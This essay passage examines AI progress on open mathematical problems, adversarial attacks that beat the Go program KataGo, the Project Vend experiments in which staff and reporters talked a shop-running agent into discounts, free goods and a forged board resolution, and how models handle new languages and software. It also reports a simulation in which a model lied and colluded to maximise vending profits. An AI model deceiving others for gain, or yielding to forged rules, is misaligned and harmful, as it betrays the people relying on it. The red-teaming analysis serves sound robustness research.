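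In *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)*, Aaronson (2026) thinks people would very likely have found a proof given some more years. He doesn't know how much PSI's research system added to the model. He also expected OpenAI to have tried the conjecture before it released hundreds of results in October, and was surprised not to find it among them. If OpenAI did try it, its system failed to solve a problem that another system solved within weeks.

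### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859, concerns where the zeta function equals zero. If it is true, the number of primes up to $x$ never differs from a standard estimate by much more than $\sqrt{x}$. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof in 17 million lines of Lean that he had found with Claude. Harrison Dupré (2026) reports in *Anthropic Mathematician Claims He’s Solved the Riemann Hypothesis Using Claude* that a written version ran to more than 250,000 pages.

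The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certifies the proof. Within a day, dozens of people had compiled the Lean code. Two independent tools confirmed that it proves the hypothesis exactly as Lean's standard library states it, and several separately written checkers accepted the proof.

Alpöge contributed more than the Anthropic employee did in the 3SUM case. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports that Alpöge spent months guiding Claude, while most of OpenAI's October results came from a single prompt. According to Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*, this proof, unlike other recent ones, seems to have required its human guide's expertise. It is therefore better evidence of what an expert and a model can do together than of what broad training achieves alone.

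### Guessing and checking

A model trained on a vast amount of past mathematics proposes a step or a whole argument, and a checker rejects it if it is wrong. The checker can be Lean or a second model that looks for gaps in the argument. The second model is quicker but less reliable than Lean. The system keeps whatever passes and tries again. If one attempt in 1,000 succeeds, 3,000 independent attempts give a 95 percent chance of at least one success. With a strict checker, the failed attempts waste only computing time.

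Checking each step helps even more. Suppose a proof needs ten steps, and the model gets each step right a tenth of the time. If it has to write the whole proof before anyone checks it, it will need about $10^{10}$ attempts. If a checker can confirm each step before the model goes on, it will need about ten attempts per step, or 100 in total.

Real proofs are harder than that, because Lean can confirm that a step is valid but not that it helps complete the proof. Endless valid steps follow from any starting point, just as Cyc could draw a trillion inferences, most of them useless. The model has to judge which steps are worth taking, and in the 3SUM session it must have judged well. If a serious attempt takes 50,000 tokens, 16 million tokens allow only 320 attempts, far too few to find the algorithm by trying combinations of known ideas at random.

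These proofs show that models can solve some open problems, but the share they can solve is harder to judge because companies that announce solved problems don't usually list the ones their models failed on. Published counts of the successes also differ. Torres gives 377 results for OpenAI's October release, while Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, gives 706.

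### New answers and new questions

The 3SUM algorithm and the Aaronson-Ambainis proof are novel by any reasonable definition, because nobody could have produced either by recalling or lightly adapting a published solution. Researchers had treated 3SUM as hard for decades, so a model that only repeated the prevailing view would have answered that the algorithm didn't exist. These results contradict Chollet's 2024 prediction that models would fail at anything truly novel.

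Still, these were new answers to problems that people had already stated exactly and shown to be important. Aaronson and Ambainis had also turned a vague puzzle about when quantum computers help into a precise question about polynomials that would settle it. Similarly, the researchers who linked 3SUM to dozens of other problems had invented a new way of asking how hard a problem is. Without their reductions, Claude's method of multiplying tables would have had no bearing on shortest paths.

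Claude's decision to attack the assumption behind the cryptography was a small step in this direction, because Claude replaced the question it had been given with a better one, although that question was already in the literature. None of the three results involved a model posing a new kind of question that mathematicians then took up.

A new proof may or may not contain new concepts. According to Williams, the mathematician Terence Tao told Patel in March 2026 that people prize problems like the Riemann hypothesis because they expect that "a new type of mathematics has to be created" or that someone must connect two areas nobody had connected. The 3SUM algorithm mostly does the second. It joins an old multiplication method to a newer web of reductions and adds one new idea about which branches to skip. The mathematician Tim Gowers made a similar observation about OpenAI's disproof of the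 unit distance conjecture in May. According to Quanta Magazine, he noted that the model had used "highly non-trivial mathematics produced by humans", but thought no human should get credit for the solution.

We would expect this if broad training gives a model a very large number of parts to combine. Torres reports that the number theorist Filippo Nuccio said the Riemann proof draws on most of the number theory of the past 50 years, and few people could know all of that well. Broad training therefore seems to help with problems that no training example covers, which is more than Patel originally claimed.

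Some recent results are harder to describe as recombination. In *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, Aaronson (2026) discusses a proof by an OpenAI model that the fastest possible method for multiplying two $n \times n$ matrices takes about $n^{9/4}$ steps. Many of his colleagues had been confident that the exponent was 2. To prove them wrong, the model had to rule out every faster method, including those nobody has thought of. Aaronson had expected this to be almost as hard as proving P ≠ NP, the most famous open question in computer science. He adds that people may need years to understand the new solutions.

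No one can yet say how many new concepts the proofs contain. Experts could make no sense of Alpöge's short outline of the Riemann proof, and Williams writes that the proof's length and rough state make it impossible to tell whether it has the new ideas that mathematicians hoped for. Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) reports that experts have worked through an OpenAI proof from October of a weaker statement, the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, and that one of them called its implications "staggering".

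In *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (September 2026), Tao and 24 other winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, accept that AI can now solve major problems. They object to AI companies racing to solve famous problems as a benchmark, because solving them was only ever a proxy for understanding. Their objection concerns the purpose of mathematics, not the models' ability, but it matters to anyone who wants to use a proof as evidence of new concepts. When people proved theorems, someone nearly always understood the solution and could apply its ideas elsewhere. The 3SUM algorithm reached that stage within weeks, with the help of two experts, but the Riemann proof has not.

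### Beyond mathematics

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan expect AI's abilities to keep improving quickly. But they see a "growing chasm" between its performance on tasks with verifiable answers and on open-ended ones.

The method of guessing and checking gives one reason to expect such a gap. Let $p$ be the share of attempts that are right and $f$ the share of wrong attempts that the checker lets through. Among the attempts it accepts, the share that are right is

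$$\frac{p}{p + (1-p)f}$$

With Lean, $f$ is practically zero, so nearly everything that passes is right, even if $p$ is tiny. But if $p$ is one in 1,000 and a checker accepts 1 percent of wrong attempts, only 9 percent of what it accepts will be right. More attempts don't raise that share, because the accepted mistakes grow in proportion to the successes. Checkers for office work are much worse. The AI judge that the Center for AI Safety built for freelance projects accepted nearly three times as many of GPT-5.5's projects as people did. Some work also can't easily be attempted many times, however good the checker is.

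The calculation doesn't apply to a model that is usually right the first time. If $p$ is 0.9, almost all the work the same checker accepts is good. Models could therefore get much better at open-ended tasks without better checkers, as long as skill gained on checkable problems carries over. Williams leaves open the possibility that it doesn't, in which case models could solve the hardest mathematical problems and still struggle to plan a wedding.

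How people and Claude divided the work on 3SUM fits the chasm. Claude found the algorithm, which a program could check. Alman and Vassilevska Williams decided which version was worth publishing, leaving out slightly faster but much more complicated algorithms they generated with Claude, and took responsibility for making the paper readable. This is weak evidence because Claude also helped with the writing, and the researchers may have wanted to make those decisions themselves even if a model could have made them.

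AI's rapid progress in mathematics was a major reason Patel shortened his forecasts. Earlier in 2026 he would have said that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, was at least most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (November 2026), he expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030.

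The inference is strongest for AI research. Someone with an idea for a better training method can train a small model with it and measure whether the error falls. That takes far more compute than running Lean, and a gain in a small model may not carry over to a large one, but the result doesn't depend on anyone's taste. Williams likewise thinks proving the Riemann hypothesis resembles some of the mathematical work that makes models more capable.

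The proofs support the forecast for every other field much less directly. They weaken one of Patel's earlier doubts, that models trained on short tasks might do badly on long ones, because Claude worked through 16 million tokens without help and reached a correct result. They have less bearing on his other doubt, about whether skills would carry over from repeatable exercises to something like starting a company, because a model can attempt a proof any number of times.

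## Opponents who search for gaps, in Go and in shopkeeping

Someone trying to defeat an AI system can often, like a model working on a proof, try as many times as they like and see whether each attempt worked. An adversary deliberately looks for the kind of unusual situation that otherwise turns up by chance, such as a blackout or a strangely lit school bus. A system that almost never fails in ordinary use may therefore fail nearly every time against a determined opponent.

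### One game in a million

Suppose a game-playing program has a flaw that one random game in a million reaches. If $q$ is that frequency, the chance of reaching the flaw at least once in $n$ games is

$$1 - (1-q)^n$$

If a flaw appears in one of every million ordinary games on average, testers who play 1,000 games have a 0.1 percent chance of finding it. An opponent who plays a million games has a 63 percent chance, and one who plays five million has a 99 percent chance. These figures assume random play, and an opponent who learns from each attempt may need far fewer games.

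Once the opponent has found the flaw, they can steer later games towards it. The program's failure rate then rises from one in a million to the share of games in which the steering works. Coverage as defined so far is an *average-case* measure. *Worst-case* coverage depends only on the situation that suits the opponent best:

$$\min_{t \in R} c(t)$$

Here $R$ is the set of situations the opponent can bring about. If even one situation in $R$ is uncovered, worst-case coverage is zero, however rare that situation is in ordinary use.

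More training therefore helps less against an adversary than on average. Suppose a program has 300 flaws of this kind, and further training has a 99 percent chance of removing each one. Ordinary failures become about a hundred times rarer, but the chance that all the flaws are gone is only $0.99^{300}$, or about 5 percent.

### A ring of stones

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines. A player captures a connected group of enemy stones by occupying every empty point next to it. KataGo, an open-source program by David Wu, learned by playing millions of games against itself. Its neural network suggests moves and estimates the chance of winning, and a search procedure uses the network to look ahead. Without search, KataGo plays about as well as one of Europe's top 100 players. When it considers 4,096 positions per move, it is much stronger than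 any person.

Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained a program purely to beat the Go program KataGo (*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, 2022). The attacker could run KataGo's network on any position but had no access to the network's weights, which stayed fixed. The attacker started against early, weak versions of KataGo and moved on to stronger ones as it began to win.

The attacker first succeeded by getting KataGo to pass too early. A game of Go ends when both players pass, and KataGo passed while it was behind under the scoring rules for computer Go. The attacker won 99.9 percent of games against KataGo playing without search, after training with about a thousandth of the computation KataGo had used. Wang and colleagues then added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing too early, and the attacker lost every game. They trained a new attacker against the patched program, using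 about 14 percent of KataGo's training computation, and it found a more serious flaw.

The new attacker opens with poor moves, and KataGo soon has a large lead. The attacker leaves a small group of stones apparently lost, and KataGo surrounds it with stones that gradually link into a ring. The attacker then surrounds the ring from the outside and captures it, which decides the game. In one analysed game, the attacker began building the inner group at move 20 and began surrounding the ring at move 74. KataGo could have saved the ring at any time before move 189, with moves that a player with a few months' experience might find. In games like this, KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning typically stays above 99 percent until shortly before the capture, often until just one move before.

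A small experiment showed that the ring itself causes the error. The researchers took a position from a real game and changed the colour of a single stone, which broke the ring. The best moves and the fate of every group stayed the same, but many versions of KataGo evaluated the two positions very differently. Rings like this are normally very rare, so few would have appeared in KataGo's games against itself.

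Looking further ahead helped KataGo, but not enough:

| Positions KataGo considers per move | Games the attacker won |
|---|---|
| None (no search) | 100% |
| 4,096 | 97% |
| 1 million | 82% |
| 10 million | 72% |

Considering ten million positions for a single move takes more than an hour on a high-end home computer. The researchers also tested KataGo on five board positions in which it still had a winning move, and it chose a losing move every time, even after considering a billion positions in each.

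The attacker is bad at Go, even though it beats a program that beats professionals. Wang and colleagues put it on a public server, where it played more than 2,300 games and ranked as a novice. One of the researchers, also a novice, beat it.

Finding the flaw took a great deal of computation, but a person who understands it can exploit it without a computer's help. Kellin Pelrine, the team's Go expert, studied the attacker's games and then, playing unaided, won 14 of 15 games against the strongest bot available on the server, a version of KataGo that someone else was running. He also won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, an advantage with which a human professional would almost never lose to anyone.

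KataGo had been public since 2019, and many professionals and enthusiasts had practised with it, but as far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited either flaw. People could judge KataGo's strength accurately from years of ordinary play, but they learned almost nothing about how to beat it.

### Training on the attack

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began training it against this weakness by starting 0.08 percent of its practice games from ring positions. By May 2023, the original attacker could not win any of 50 games against KataGo, even when KataGo considered only 32 positions per move. But after some further training, the attacker won 47 percent of games against the same network considering 4,096 positions per move.

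Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested this defence and two others in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024). For the second, they ran nine rounds in which an attacker trained against the current defender, and the defender then trained against that attacker. For the third, they replaced KataGo's type of neural network with a transformer, which can compare distant points directly. KataGo's network builds up its view of the board from small neighbourhoods, which might explain why it misjudges a ring that stretches across much of the board.

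In each case, they then trained new attackers:

| Defence | New attack | Positions defender considers per move | Attack's wins | Attack's training computation, relative to defender's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Practice on ring positions, to December 2023 | Gift of two stones | 512 | 91% | 6% |
| Practice on ring positions, to May 2024 | Larger ring | 4,096 | 75% | 9% |
| Same | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% | 9% |
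| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Ring with a small group inside | 4,096 | 59% | 26% |
| Same | Long ring, many stones open to capture | 512 | 81% | 5% |
| Transformer network | Ring on a crowded board | 65,536 | 78% | 467% |

The first two defences worked well against attacks the defenders had trained on. In the nine rounds, each new defender soon won more than 95 percent of games against the previous attacker. The defences worked much less well against attacks the defenders had not met. One of these was the gift attack, a new kind of attack in which KataGo needlessly let the attacker take two stones. KataGo could normally have captured one back, but a rule against repeating an earlier position made that recapture illegal.

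Tseng and colleagues could train the transformer for only a small fraction of the time KataGo had trained, and the attack on it used over four times as much computation as training the network did. A transformer that has trained for longer may be much harder to attack. But the original attacker won 2.5 percent of games against the transformer with no further training, so the flaw doesn't come only from the older type of network. The researchers suspect that a cause is training by self-play, in which a program meets only an opponent that makes the same mistakes.

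Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024) took a related approach in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, combining the two types of network. On 24 games from the original ring attack, the mixed network cut the attack's chance of success from 70 to 24 percent. That is an improvement in judging rings, but the test used existing games, and no attacker trained against the new network. The experience with KataGo suggests that such a test gives little idea of how the network would do against a new attack.

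The new rings differ in size, position and what lies inside them. To a person these differences are minor, and Tseng and colleagues note that anyone can easily tell a novice how to defend, which is to capture the inner group first. KataGo practiced on ring positions for nearly a year and a half and still didn't learn a rule that covered them all. These positions were never more than a few tenths of a percent of its games, but in the nine rounds, where 18 percent of the defender's games were against an attacker, the defender still lost to new rings. Among the cases so far, this is the clearest one in which a huge amount of training has not made up for slow learning.

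The defences did make attacks harder. Against the defender from the nine rounds, the attack that won 81 percent of games at 512 positions per move won 4 percent at 4,096. Finding the attacks in those rounds took 18 times as much computation as training against them. Tseng and colleagues therefore think that a large enough collection of attacks might fully protect a Go program, if researchers can find a way to produce them with less computation.

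### A shop in the office

A language model might be harder to trick than a Go program, because its training text covers fraud, haggling and bookkeeping, while a Go program is trained only on Go. In 2025 Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that tests AI systems, had a version of Claude run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The shop consisted of a fridge, some baskets and a tablet for payment. The agent, called Claudius, had no specific training in running a shop. It chose the stock, set prices and dealt with customers through the workplace chat program Slack.

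Most customers were Anthropic employees, who immediately tried to make Claudius misbehave. Anthropic reports that they talked it into handing out discount codes and then lowering prices it had already quoted. It gave away some items, including a tungsten cube, and sold other cubes for less than it had paid. One employee asked why it gave staff a 25 percent discount when they made up 99 percent of its customers. Claudius agreed that this was a problem and announced that it would stop offering discount codes, but it resumed within days.

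Some of Claudius's mistakes had nothing to do with tricks. When a customer offered $100 for six cans of a soft drink that cost $15 online, Claudius only promised to keep the request in mind. For a while, it also told people to send payments to an account that didn't exist. The shop lost money partly through poor business sense and partly through gullibility.

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a second phase, in which the company switched to newer models and gave Claudius better tools. The agent could now see what it had paid for each item, compare suppliers in a web browser, keep records of customers and collect payment before placing an order. It also had to check prices and delivery times before making an offer. The shop expanded to New York and London, and weeks with a loss became rare.

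Anthropic considers the compulsory checks among the most effective changes. They raised prices and lengthened waiting times, but made both more realistic. Such a check applies to every order, so it can work even when the agent detects nothing suspicious.

Anthropic also added a second agent, Seymour Cash, to act as chief executive and keep Claudius disciplined. Discounts fell by about 80 percent, and the number of free items halved. But refunds tripled and store credits doubled, and both cost the shop the full price of the item. Cash refused more than 100 of Claudius's requests to be lenient with customers but approved about eight times as many. Anthropic suspects that the shop became profitable in spite of Cash. The two agents ran on the same model, so Cash was likely to miss whatever Claudius missed. KataGo had a similar weakness because it practiced against itself.

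Customers still found new tricks. One employee claimed, without evidence, that a whole department had voted for a particular name for the chief executive, and Claudius accepted it. After more suggestions, Claudius announced that another employee, Mihir, was now the actual chief executive, and the people running the project had to step in. Both agents also welcomed a contract to buy onions in January at a price fixed in advance, until someone pointed out that a 1958 US law bans trading in onion futures.

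The financial results improved partly because the customers had become easier. Anthropic reports that its employees had grown tired of pressing for discounts and that attempts to trick the agents had slowed. In the coverage formula, $p(t)$ had fallen for the situations Claudius handled worst. Anthropic therefore invited reporters at the *Wall Street Journal* to run the shop in their newsroom.

The reporters did far more damage. In the *Journal*'s account, republished by To Vima, Claudius gave away nearly all its stock within days, including a PlayStation 5 that someone had talked it into buying for "marketing purposes". In a passage quoted in FlowingData's *AI vending machine gets tested* (2025), the *Journal*'s director of data journalism told Claudius that it was breaking a made-up company rule and demanded that it stop charging, and all prices dropped to zero. According to The Decoder's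 *Anthropic's AI kiosk agent bought a PlayStation 5, ordered a live fish*, the staff also faked a board resolution, which both Claudius and Cash accepted. The shop lost over $1,000 in three weeks.

Anthropic reported that the agent had become much better at dealing with honest customers but could still be fooled by dishonest ones, so average-case coverage had risen with little change in the worst case. KataGo failed because it had seen too few rings, but a language model has read countless descriptions of fraud, so the cause here is probably different. Anthropic suspects that many of the problems came from training the model to be helpful. Agreeing to a reasonable request is right in most conversations, so an adversary only has to make an unreasonable request look reasonable.

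That tendency may not last. In July 2026 Andon Labs published new results from a simulation in which models run a vending business for a year. *AI Got Downright Ruthless When Told to Run a Vending Machine* (LampLighter, 2026) relays *TechCrunch*'s summary that Claude Opus 5 lied and colluded its way to the best performance yet. A model that deceives others for profit is clearly less eager to please, though it might still believe a forged document. The deception is also an obvious problem for anyone who wants to employ such an agent.

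Models can also succeed in hostile settings as the attacker. The UK AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra broke into the institute's hardest simulated company network in every completed run. The institute had disabled the model's cyber safeguards. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that no security team was defending the network and that a setup error gave the model a head start.

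### People can be tricked too

Human shop assistants also give discounts to persistent customers, and companies pay forged invoices. Few human shopkeepers would have known about the onion law either. The newsroom test had no human shopkeeper for comparison, so the number of tricks that worked on Claudius doesn't show how much more gullible it was than a person.

Tseng and colleagues suggest that a system should pass only if a person of ordinary skill could not take over at any point and, deliberately and consistently, do much better. KataGo fails, because an amateur who took over at the right moment could defend against these attacks virtually every time. Claudius probably also fails in the case of the free goods, because most shop assistants would at least call a manager before setting every price to zero.

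A person may also learn from a single loss. Someone who lost a ring of stones the way the bot did against Pelrine would probably be suspicious the next time they saw one forming, and would be unlikely to lose 14 games out of 15. The bot's weights stayed the same between games, so it could not learn from its losses. An attacker can also perfect a trick on a private copy of a program before using it on the real one, whereas an accountant would get tired or suspicious long before anyone had rehearsed a fraud on them a million times.

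On the other hand, a developer who fixes a program can send the fix to every copy. Suppose a swindler tries the same $20 trick once a day in each of 10,000 shops. If identical agents run the shops and all fall for it, they lose $200,000 a day. If people run them and one in ten falls for it, but only once, the total loss is $20,000. The agents lose less only if the developer fixes them within about two and a half hours. Waymo's school-bus correction took 18 days. Once every copy has the fix, though, the agents have the advantage against this trick, because new employees would still have to learn about it.

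The Go results weaken that advantage, since a slightly different ring defeated the patched program. They also suggest that asking for help, as Waymo's cars do, works badly against an adversary, who can choose situations the system doesn't recognize as problems. KataGo estimated its chance of winning at more than 99 percent, and Cash called the onion contract "Brilliant!" Fixed limits that apply whether or not the system detects a problem, such as capping discounts or requiring a person to approve any storewide price change, should hold up better, though they also prevent some good deals.

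Tseng and colleagues raise the possibility of defending a program by updating it while an attacker is still learning to exploit it. A shopkeeping agent could do something similar without changing its weights, by writing down each trick and reading its notes before it answers. Claudius already had a tool for keeping notes but still went back to offering discount codes within days. Newer models may use notes more reliably, but an adversary can attack the notes too. A customer who can persuade the agent that a false rule exists may also persuade it to write the rule down.

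## Facts, tools and workplaces that appear after training

A shopkeeping agent with only honest customers would still fall behind, because suppliers, prices and laws change after its training ends. Chollet stressed this kind of change to Patel in 2024. How far a model falls behind depends on how fast the job changes and how much of the change the model can pick up without new training.

Suppose that new tasks replace 2 percent of a job's tasks each month. A model that began with full coverage and can't adapt will, after $m$ months, lack a share of

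$$1 - 0.98^m$$

which is about 11 percent after six months and 22 percent after a year. If the developer retrains it on the current tasks every month, the share never rises above 2 percent. That is optimistic, because collecting examples, training and testing all take time. If each monthly update reflects the job as it was three months earlier, the model lacks between 6 and 8 percent.

In-session learning can close much of the gap without any retraining. If the model can work out a share $s$ of the new tasks from the material in front of it, the share it fails at falls to

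$$(1-s)(1 - 0.98^m)$$

With $s = 0.8$, that is 2.3 percent after six months, close to the maximum that remains with monthly retraining. Nobody has measured $s$ for a whole job, but researchers have measured something similar for languages and software that were rare in models' training data.

### A language from one book

Patel's 2024 example involved Kalamang, a language spoken in Indonesian Papua that hardly appears on the web. Tanzer and colleagues built a test in which a model receives a grammar book, a word list and a few hundred translated sentences, then translates short sentences between Kalamang and English.

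Aycock, Stap and colleagues (2024), in *Can LLMs Really Learn to Translate a Low-Resource Language*, separated the book's explanations from its examples to see which did the work. They used Gemini 1.5 Flash, a cheaper model than Gemini 1.5 Pro, and scored its translations from 0 to 100 by how closely the letters and words matched a reference translation:

| Material in the session | English to Kalamang | Kalamang to English |
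|---|---|---|
| None | 11.0 | 12.7 |
| The book's explanations only | 22.6 | 27.5 |
| The book's example sentences and word pairs only | 30.8 | 34.7 |
| The whole book | 34.4 | 34.4 |
| The whole book, the word list and extra sentences | 43.7 | 46.1 |
| The word list and all the sentences, without explanations | 40.7 | 46.6 |

Gemini learned something in the session, but it got little from the explanations, which make up over 80 percent of the book. They didn't improve its translations into English. They seemed to help a little with translations into Kalamang, but Aycock and colleagues could attribute that gain to the extra Kalamang words that happened to appear in the explanations. Gemini was using the book more like a phrasebook than a grammar. This fits Chollet's guess that it was filling in a template it already had from other languages.

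One result from the same experiment favours updating the weights. Aycock and colleagues trained a small translation model on the book's roughly 1,200 example sentences, which took about an hour on one graphics processor. It scored 34.2 when translating into Kalamang, almost the same as Gemini with the whole book. Training for a narrow skill doesn't always need vast amounts of data, at least when it starts from a model that already translates many other languages.

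Earlier studies had compared models with a person who studied the same materials. Aycock and colleagues consider that comparison somewhat flawed, because the person could keep learning from the test sentences. In Google's version, the person also rated the model's translations and their own, though they weren't fluent in Kalamang.

Models can get better at using such materials, and the improvement can carry over to new languages. In *Reinforcement Learning Elicits Contextual Learning of Unseen Language Translation*, Šnajdr, Vamvas and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to translate eleven other languages with dictionary entries, example sentences and grammar passages in view, rewarding it for translations close to the reference. On five new languages from unrelated families, including Kalamang, its average score rose from 18 to 27 on a similar scale. When they instead trained the model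 to reproduce the reference translations, it did better on the languages it had practised, but its average on the five new ones fell to 9.

Grammar passages still contributed least. Leaving them out lowered the model's score on translation into Kalamang by 1.5 points, compared with 7.3 for the example sentences and 8.4 for the dictionary.

### Software the model hasn't seen

New software is a more common problem than new human languages, and a computer can check the results. In June 2024 Huawei released Cangjie, a general-purpose programming language. Shen, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging the Knowledge Void*, gave three models 155 short programming problems to solve in it:

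| Model | No documentation | One search of the documentation | Up to five searches | Documentation and a way to run code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 3.2% | 40.0% | 47.1% | 63.2% |
| Qwen3-Max | 7.7% | 46.5% | 52.9% | 73.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 45.2% | 59.4% | 65.8% | 81.9% |

Sonnet's 45 percent without documentation suggests that its training data already included some Cangjie. In the last column, the models could browse the manual, run fragments of code and test drafts for up to 15 turns. When Shen and colleagues took away the ability to run code, Qwen3-Max's score fell to 53.6 percent, about the same as with searches alone. If new tasks at work were as easy to pick up as Cangjie was for Sonnet, a model not retrained for six months would fail at only about 2 percent of its tasks.

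Running code made an even bigger difference with deliberately awkward programming languages. *EsoLang-Bench* (Sharma and Chopra, 2026) tested models on 80 standard problems in five such languages, with the documentation in the prompt. The best models solved all of the problems in Python but no more than 11 percent in any of the five languages. A follow-up, *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages* (Sharma, Thorat and Chopra, 2026), gave models a workspace where they could keep files and run programs any number of times. GPT-5.4 then solved 99.7 percent of the problems across four of the languages. In Brainfuck, which has only eight commands, it solved 99 percent, up from 6 percent with five rounds of corrections.

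The strongest models mostly wrote Python programs that generated Brainfuck instead of writing it directly, and they reused parts of those programs on later problems. When the researchers forbade this, GPT-5.4 dropped from 79 solved problems to 29, and Claude Opus 4.6 from 64 to 27. The models had turned tasks in an unfamiliar language into tasks in a familiar one, which is a very effective kind of recombination. These languages are unfamiliar rather than new, since they are decades old and have some public code.

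The follow-up also compared the models' results with their scores on ordinary programming. Kimi K2.5 and Opus 4.6 scored similarly on SWE-bench Verified, at 76.8 and 79.6 percent, but on the unfamiliar languages Kimi scored 11 percent and Opus 87. Two models with nearly the same coverage of current tasks can therefore differ greatly in how well they handle new ones.

Documentation helps a model less when the model can't run code. *To See is Not to Master* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested older models on two recent code libraries and gave them exact descriptions of every function they needed. DeepSeek-V3's score on one library rose only from 30 to 39 percent. In a typical failure, a weaker model passed raw data to a function that, according to its description, needed the data converted first. Running the code once would have exposed the error, so current agents, which can run code,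 would probably catch many such mistakes.

Zhang and colleagues then had models write practice problems and solutions from a library's documentation. They discarded the ones that failed automatic checks and trained the models on the rest. This raised scores by 14 to 32 points compared with having no documentation. The method needs no records of people using the library, so a developer could start on the day the library comes out.

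Looking things up and testing code both depend on the model noticing that its knowledge may be out of date. *LibEvoBench* (Cipollone, Titov and colleagues, 2026) tested models without tools on 29 versions of three popular Python libraries. GPT-5.5 scored 92 percent on unchanged functions and 86 percent on changed ones, and the gap was widest for the newest versions. A short description of the needed function raised accuracy by 10 to 20 points, but stating which version the project used made no difference.

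A model without information about a change to a function often uses a familiar function that still runs. Because the code produces no error message, nothing prompts the model to check the documentation. Waymo's cars passed school buses in 2025 for a similar reason.

### What an employee learns in six months

In *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, Patel describes what a new employee learns in the first six months: how the parts of the organization fit together, how to work with its systems and people on a larger project, and which mistakes recur. Much of this isn't in any manual, and no compiler will report an error if someone gets it wrong.

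There is little public evidence about agents that stay in one job for months. Anthropic's AI shopkeeper, Claudius, improved over time, but largely because people changed its models, tools and rules, not because it learned from its mistakes.

A smaller example comes from Patel's own office. In an advertisement in Patel (2026), *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement*, he describes an assistant called Grok Bot that reads transcripts of rough cuts and suggests edits, using a file of his preferences. An advertisement is weak evidence of quality, but it shows the kind of product on sale in September 2026, one that adapts to a customer through written notes. Two months later, in Patel (2026), *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, he said that GPT-6 can solve Millennium Prize problems "but it can't be my video editor".

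John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, described a similar pattern in the September discussion. People are amazed by each new model, but after about a month of use it starts to feel dumb. That may be because users run into its fixed weaknesses, or because they have learned more about the job and the model hasn't.

### Notes and longer sessions

The simplest way to preserve what a model learns is to have it write notes, but Patel doubts that notes can teach a skill. He argues that nobody would learn the saxophone in a class where each student made one attempt, left at the first mistake and was replaced by another who had only the written instructions of all the earlier students.

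Sharma and colleagues ran something close to this experiment with the awkward programming languages. They wrote up the strategy that Opus 4.6 had used and gave it to weaker models as advice. Claude Sonnet 4.6 solved 12 of the 80 Brainfuck problems both with and without the advice. Then they gave Sonnet a small library of working code, based mainly on Opus's sessions, with no solutions to the test problems. Sonnet solved 64, as many as Opus. The still weaker Claude Haiku 4.5 went only from 4 to 7. The written advice didn't help Sonnet, much as Patel would expect, but unlike a saxophone student, a model can also leave its successor working tools.

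Zvi Mowshowitz made a similar objection to the analogy in *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*, a reply to an earlier essay by Patel. A user can give a model hundreds of thousands of words of examples, build programs for it and restart the same "student" from the same point as often as necessary. Patel had complained that a model learns his writing style four paragraphs into an essay and then loses it when the session ends. Mowshowitz proposes starting the next session with a collection of these corrected paragraphs. He also points out that companies spend years training people, and that few have put comparable effort into setting up an AI system for one job.

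Another option is never to end the session. This uses more memory, and a system that runs out of room has to summarize, which leaves things out. Patel has seen Claude Code undo an improvement that he and the model had worked hard on, because the summary didn't mention the reason for it. Mowshowitz suggests putting the reason in a comment next to the code, as a careful programmer would.

Patel's figures for the memory cost of long sessions come from a short calculation. Llama 3 70B has 70 billion weights of 16 bits each and trained on 15 trillion tokens, so its weights hold

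$$\frac{70 \times 10^9 \times 16}{15 \times 10^{12}} \approx 0.075 \text{ bits per token}$$

During a session, each of the model's 80 layers stores two lists of 1,024 numbers for every token, at two bytes a number:

$$80 \times 2 \times 1{,}024 \times 2 = 327{,}680 \text{ bytes} = 320 \text{ kilobytes}$$

The 35-million-fold difference measures storage, not knowledge. Training text is so repetitive that most tokens add almost nothing new, while the session memory keeps a separate record of every token so the model can refer back to it.

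Patel thinks learning is also useful partly because it compresses experience heavily. People get better at a job by remembering a few lessons, not every detail of every day. He mentions that some people can recall random tables of numbers years later but have trouble with abstractions and metaphors.

### Putting lessons into the weights

Developers already retrain often. Nathan Lambert predicted in *What comes next with reinforcement learning* that as practice by trial and error took up more of training, companies would release intermediate versions more frequently, and that this would feel like continual learning. GPT-6 Astra came out in September 2026 and GPT-6.2 Astra in November, which fits his prediction. A new release doesn't guarantee newer facts, though, because developers may have added practice without adding recent text.

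Learning directly from use is much rarer. Patel's example is Cursor Tab, which suggests the next edit while a programmer types. It learns from which suggestions people accept and handles over 400 million requests a day. All those requests train it towards the same objective, so each user's choices help improve the suggestions for everyone else.

Suppose programmers accept one style of suggestion 51 percent of the time and another 50 percent. By the formula used earlier for legal strategies, detecting the difference reliably takes about 78,000 suggestions in total. Cursor collects that many in 17 seconds. A human colleague could learn one programmer's preference by asking, but a system learning only from that programmer's responses to 400 suggestions a day would need more than six months, and by then the programmer might be working on something else.

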